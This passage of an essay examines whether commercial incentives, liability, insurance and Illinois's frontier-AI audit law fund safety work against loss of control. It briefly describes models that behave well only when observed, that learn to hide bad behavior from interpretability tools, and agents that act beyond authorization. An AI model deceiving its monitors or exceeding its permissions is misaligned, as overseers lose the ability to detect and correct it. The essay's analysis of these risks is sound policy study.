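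Nobody outside Anthropic could have compelled it to refuse, and the strongest outside pressure came from the government, which wanted it to give way. The refusal is good evidence that the founders will take a large commercial risk for a principle. It is weaker evidence about how they would handle the risk of losing control of AI, because refusing to let a customer use Claude for surveillance does not slow down work on the next Claude. The commitment Anthropic kept that week limited what one customer could do and did not require the company to fall behind OpenAI, whereas the commitment it dropped could have required that.

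### The next tests

Anthropic's policy may soon be tested. In its November 2 amendment, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which would trigger extra safety requirements. If it then carries out those requirements even though they slow it down, that will be the best evidence so far that the policy can withstand commercial pressure. If it loosens the definition or the requirements just before they apply, as critics think it did with security in 2025, the policy will look more like a description of what the company was going to do anyway.

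Embedded evaluators could gather more systematic evidence by recording each time safety staff asked for a delay, how long they wanted, what it would have cost and what executives decided. Requests made while a rival was about to release a model would be the most informative. If executives refused short delays at those times but granted them at others, the public would know that commercial pressure was outweighing safety concerns, even if the company never formally broke a promise.

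Anthropic could also make a promise that it can't easily take back, for example by writing its 14-day wait into its charter and letting only the trust waive it. Its lawyers would worry about a rival that did not wait, so the clause could apply only while OpenAI and Google had accepted the same one. That would remove Anthropic's main objection to binding itself, which is the fear of losing to less careful companies. If it still refused, there would have to be another reason.

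## Whether customers pay for the safety that prevents catastrophe

Anthropic would find its promises easier to keep if customers paid extra for them. Businesses do pay for some kinds of safety, such as a model that gives correct answers, keeps their data private and ignores instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. A buyer soon notices if a model does these things badly. Preventing loss of control over AI is different because nearly all the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

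### What a buyer would pay for: an example

Suppose a company worth $100 million uses an AI agent and can add safeguards that cost $50,000 a year each. Error checking halves a 10% yearly chance of a mistake that would cost the company $2 million, so it is worth $100,000 a year to the company. Protection against loss of control lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in ten million, which is worth $1 million a year to the world. But the company cannot lose more than the $100 million it is worth, so this protection is worth $10 a year to the company.

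Monitoring stops the agent from doing things nobody authorized. Suppose that each year it prevents $40,000 of damage to the company's own systems and $60,000 of damage to other companies, and that it lowers the risk of catastrophe half as much as the specialized protection does.

| Safeguard | Worth to the buyer | Worth to others, from fewer ordinary accidents | Worth to others, from a lower risk of catastrophe | Does the buyer pay $50,000? |
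|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error checking | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Monitoring | $40,000 | $60,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Protection against loss of control | $10 | $0 | $1,000,000 | No |

The company buys only error checking, although monitoring is worth 12 times what it costs.

Customers could not fully solve this problem even by sharing the cost. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Suppose a safeguard built into Claude lowered the yearly chance of the same catastrophe by one in 10,000, a reduction worth $1 billion a year to the world. If each of these customers were worth $100 million, the safeguard would be worth $10,000 a year to each and $119 million a year to all of them combined, about 12% of its value to the world. Each customer would also prefer to let the others pay.

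The example leaves out that the company's owners and staff want to stay alive. But one company's choice of supplier hardly changes their chances of survival, so even a frightened executive has little reason to pay much more for safety.

The commercial strategy is most promising for safeguards like monitoring. A customer whose agent deletes files or breaks into someone else's computers wants that to stop, and so does anyone worried about losing control of AI. Their interests diverge when the customer can't see the problem. Training might teach a model to behave well all the time or only when somebody is likely to notice, and the customer would be equally pleased with either. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, and protection against a catastrophe that has never happened is an extreme case.

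Buyers may even pay to avoid some safeguards. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude. Mowshowitz mentions data retention issues with Claude Fable when explaining Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth. A developer that keeps records of customers' activity to catch misuse asks them to give up some privacy for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

### What businesses seem to want

Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, which "value trust and reliability". This is believable, but trust and reliability mostly benefit the buyer. Anthropic's sales also don't measure how much customers value its caution, since many may choose Claude because it writes good code.

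Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms, from the first half of 2026. Their leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). The survey is not evidence that safety wins sales, or that buyers ignore safety, since they can judge a purchase by its productivity and still refuse to buy something unsafe. Anthropic itself tells investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

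The spread of cheap Chinese models is evidence that some buyers won't pay more for caution. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting downloadable Chinese models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. According to The Record, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The investor Tunguz also describes Coinbase, Lindy, Harvey and Cursor replacing frontier models with open-source ones, though he doesn't say where those models come from. He writes that the companies spend the savings on more AI use.

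Many businesses will not pay much more for a careful developer's model when a cheaper one does the job. This may not be reckless. A company can run a downloaded model on its own computers and keep its data away from every AI developer, which may look like the safer choice. A model some months behind the frontier may also be less likely to escape control than the one it replaces. But cheap rivals leave Anthropic with less money for safety work that customers don't notice.

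### Companies that sell safety without building frontier models

Supporters of safety vendors want to use whatever demand for safety exists without adding another competitor to the AI race. A vendor can develop a test once and sell it to several developers that would never share their own work with each other. Its revenue lets it grow without donations. If its product works, legislators can require something similar, and developers will find it hard to argue that the requirement is impossible to meet.

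The security company Irregular tests how well AI models can carry out and withstand cyberattacks. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. OpenAI and Anthropic had already used its tests.

Goodfire, the interpretability company that OpenAI later chose as an embedded assessor, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. It has worked with the Arc Institute, which does biological research, and with the Japanese retailer Rakuten, which used Goodfire's methods to find personal information in messages to AI agents.

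The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company checks AI agents against a standard it wrote and arranges insurance for the ones that pass. It raised $15 million in 2025, and its customers include the voice company ElevenLabs.

Their independence is the most obvious worry. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a vendor that tests those models could lose much of its revenue by offending one company. Goodfire has an unusual version of this problem, because it is assessing OpenAI while one of its investors is OpenAI's main rival. METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment, but it needs donors instead.

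Vendors' products can have capability spillovers too, since a tool that shows why a model fails helps the model's developer build a better one. Training a model to score well on an interpretability tool may also teach it to hide bad behavior from the tool, which would leave the developer with one less way to detect deception.

Vendors also have to work on problems that customers will pay to solve. Rakuten wanted to protect personal information, which is useful but has little to do with superintelligence. Similar methods might one day detect a model that is planning to deceive people. But a company with limited staff will usually improve the product that brings in money, and customers may never order a tool that detects deceptive models.

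### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022 as a for-profit alignment company. Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and published large language models. EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022) lists the company's backers, including the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the Collison brothers (founders of the payments company Stripe), and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November.

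Conjecture wanted to scale up alignment research and fund it commercially. One of its early products, a transcription tool called Verbalize, might have paid for safety research but did not make frontier models any safer. The company also worked on "cognitive emulation", its term for AI that would reason in ways people could follow.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, which campaigns to ban superintelligence.

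Leahy already wanted a halt while he was running Conjecture, so the end of the business was not his only reason for campaigning. He signed the 2023 pause letter, and later that year he worked with ControlAI to persuade governments to stop the development of AI as capable as people. He and Alfour also criticized people who privately wanted AI progress to stop but asked for less in public. In 2023 he also argued that interpretability research would probably do more harm than good by default, though Conjecture had done some itself.

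Conjecture's history is evidence that a safety company can't easily pay for long-term research by selling ordinary software. It is weaker evidence about Irregular or Goodfire, because their customers buy the safety work itself. Leahy's choice also reflects his view of the danger, since a founder who thinks superintelligence must not be built has good reason to prefer lobbying to selling software, even if the software sells well.

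### Liability

Courts can create some of the demand for safety that customers do not. In the example, if the company has to pay for the damage its agent does to others, monitoring saves it $100,000 a year instead of $40,000, so it pays the $50,000. Everyone else gets the $500,000 of protection against catastrophe for free.

But protection against loss of control is still worth only $10 to the company, because a court cannot take more than the company is worth. A developer worth $1 trillion has a stronger incentive, though it would bear at most a tenth of a $10 trillion loss.

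Liability works better for the harms that Chakravorti has collected with the charity Oxfam in a register of 103 AI risks. In one of Chakravorti's examples, a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged a person in the Netherlands. Such a victim can sue, and the responsible organization can afford to pay. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's shareholders have their own reason to want a public account of the costs that now fall on other people, because the shareholders could eventually bear those costs themselves.

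The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extending liability to catastrophes by having courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a disaster. The punitive damages would reflect the risk the developer took. Suppose an accident does $1 million of damage and had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe was $1 billion, so the developer would owe about $1 billion on top of the ordinary compensation. The added damages would matter after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where compensation for the actual damage would hardly affect OpenAI's budget.

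A judge or jury would have to estimate that one in 10,000, and experts disagree about such numbers by much more than a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be a thousand times as large. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by setting fixed penalties for dangerous near misses.

Liability can also make companies less open. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company that expects opponents to quote its warnings in court has a reason to write fewer of them, unless the law protects honest disclosure.

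### Insurance

An insurer charges for risk before anything goes wrong. If it charges less to cover an AI agent with good monitoring, the buyer saves money this year by having that monitoring. Fire insurers have long encouraged sprinklers this way. The insurer also has a reason to check that the monitoring works, because it will have to pay for the damage if the monitoring fails.

This fails for the largest losses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. No insurer has the money to pay a $10 trillion claim, though the premium may be affordable. A one in 10,000 yearly chance of that loss would cost $1 billion a year to insure, before the insurer's expenses and profit, and Anthropic took in $17 billion in a single quarter.

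A government could charge the $1 billion as a fee and reduce it for developers with better safeguards. That would give developers the right incentive even though the money could never compensate the victims. But the government would have to set the fee without the record of past accidents that insurers normally use. A fee based on a guess could still be better than today's fee of zero, though companies would argue hard for a lower one.

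### The Illinois audit law

A law can also make developers buy a safety service whether or not their customers want it. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to do this for frontier AI. It did so even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5.

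The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cooley (2026) describes the law as a possible move from disclosure toward outside verification. From January 1, 2028, developers above the revenue threshold must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that reaches the threshold later has 90 days to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. Developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

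This guarantees some business for auditors and gives vendors a reason to develop better tests. Demand may also spread to ordinary companies. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) predicts that developers and large customers will pass the duties on through contracts and purchasing rules. Airia sells software for documenting compliance, so it would benefit if this happened, but companies do often ask suppliers to prove that they meet a legal standard.

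The audit is still a limited safeguard against catastrophe. It checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. An auditor might confirm that a company ran all the tests it promised for loss of control without knowing whether those tests would detect it.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The law has rules on independence and experience, but an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among factories that hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory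 met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

Illinois could copy most of that design by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder than remeasuring smoke, because alignment is hard to measure. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which developers would still hire their auditors but the government would license and oversee those auditors. Virginia is studying a similar system. The threat of losing a license would make auditors less eager to please developers, as long as the government sometimes checks their work.

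### What would settle the question

A developer could test demand by offering businesses extra monitoring at randomly chosen prices. It would truthfully tell some of them how the monitoring protects their own systems, and others how it protects the public. If the second group bought it only when it was nearly free, that would suggest businesses will pay little to protect the public, and it would be much better evidence than surveys about trust.

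Vendors could publish what share of their revenue comes from preventing catastrophe, from ordinary reliability and privacy, and from their largest customer. If spending on outside testing rises after 2028 mainly among developers above the revenue threshold in Illinois's law, the law is creating the demand. But there will be few companies to compare, and some will buy tests before 2028 to prepare.

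Regulators could test auditors by secretly arranging for a developer to break one of its own safety rules in a harmless way, and seeing whether auditors chosen by developers reported the violation as often as auditors assigned by the state.
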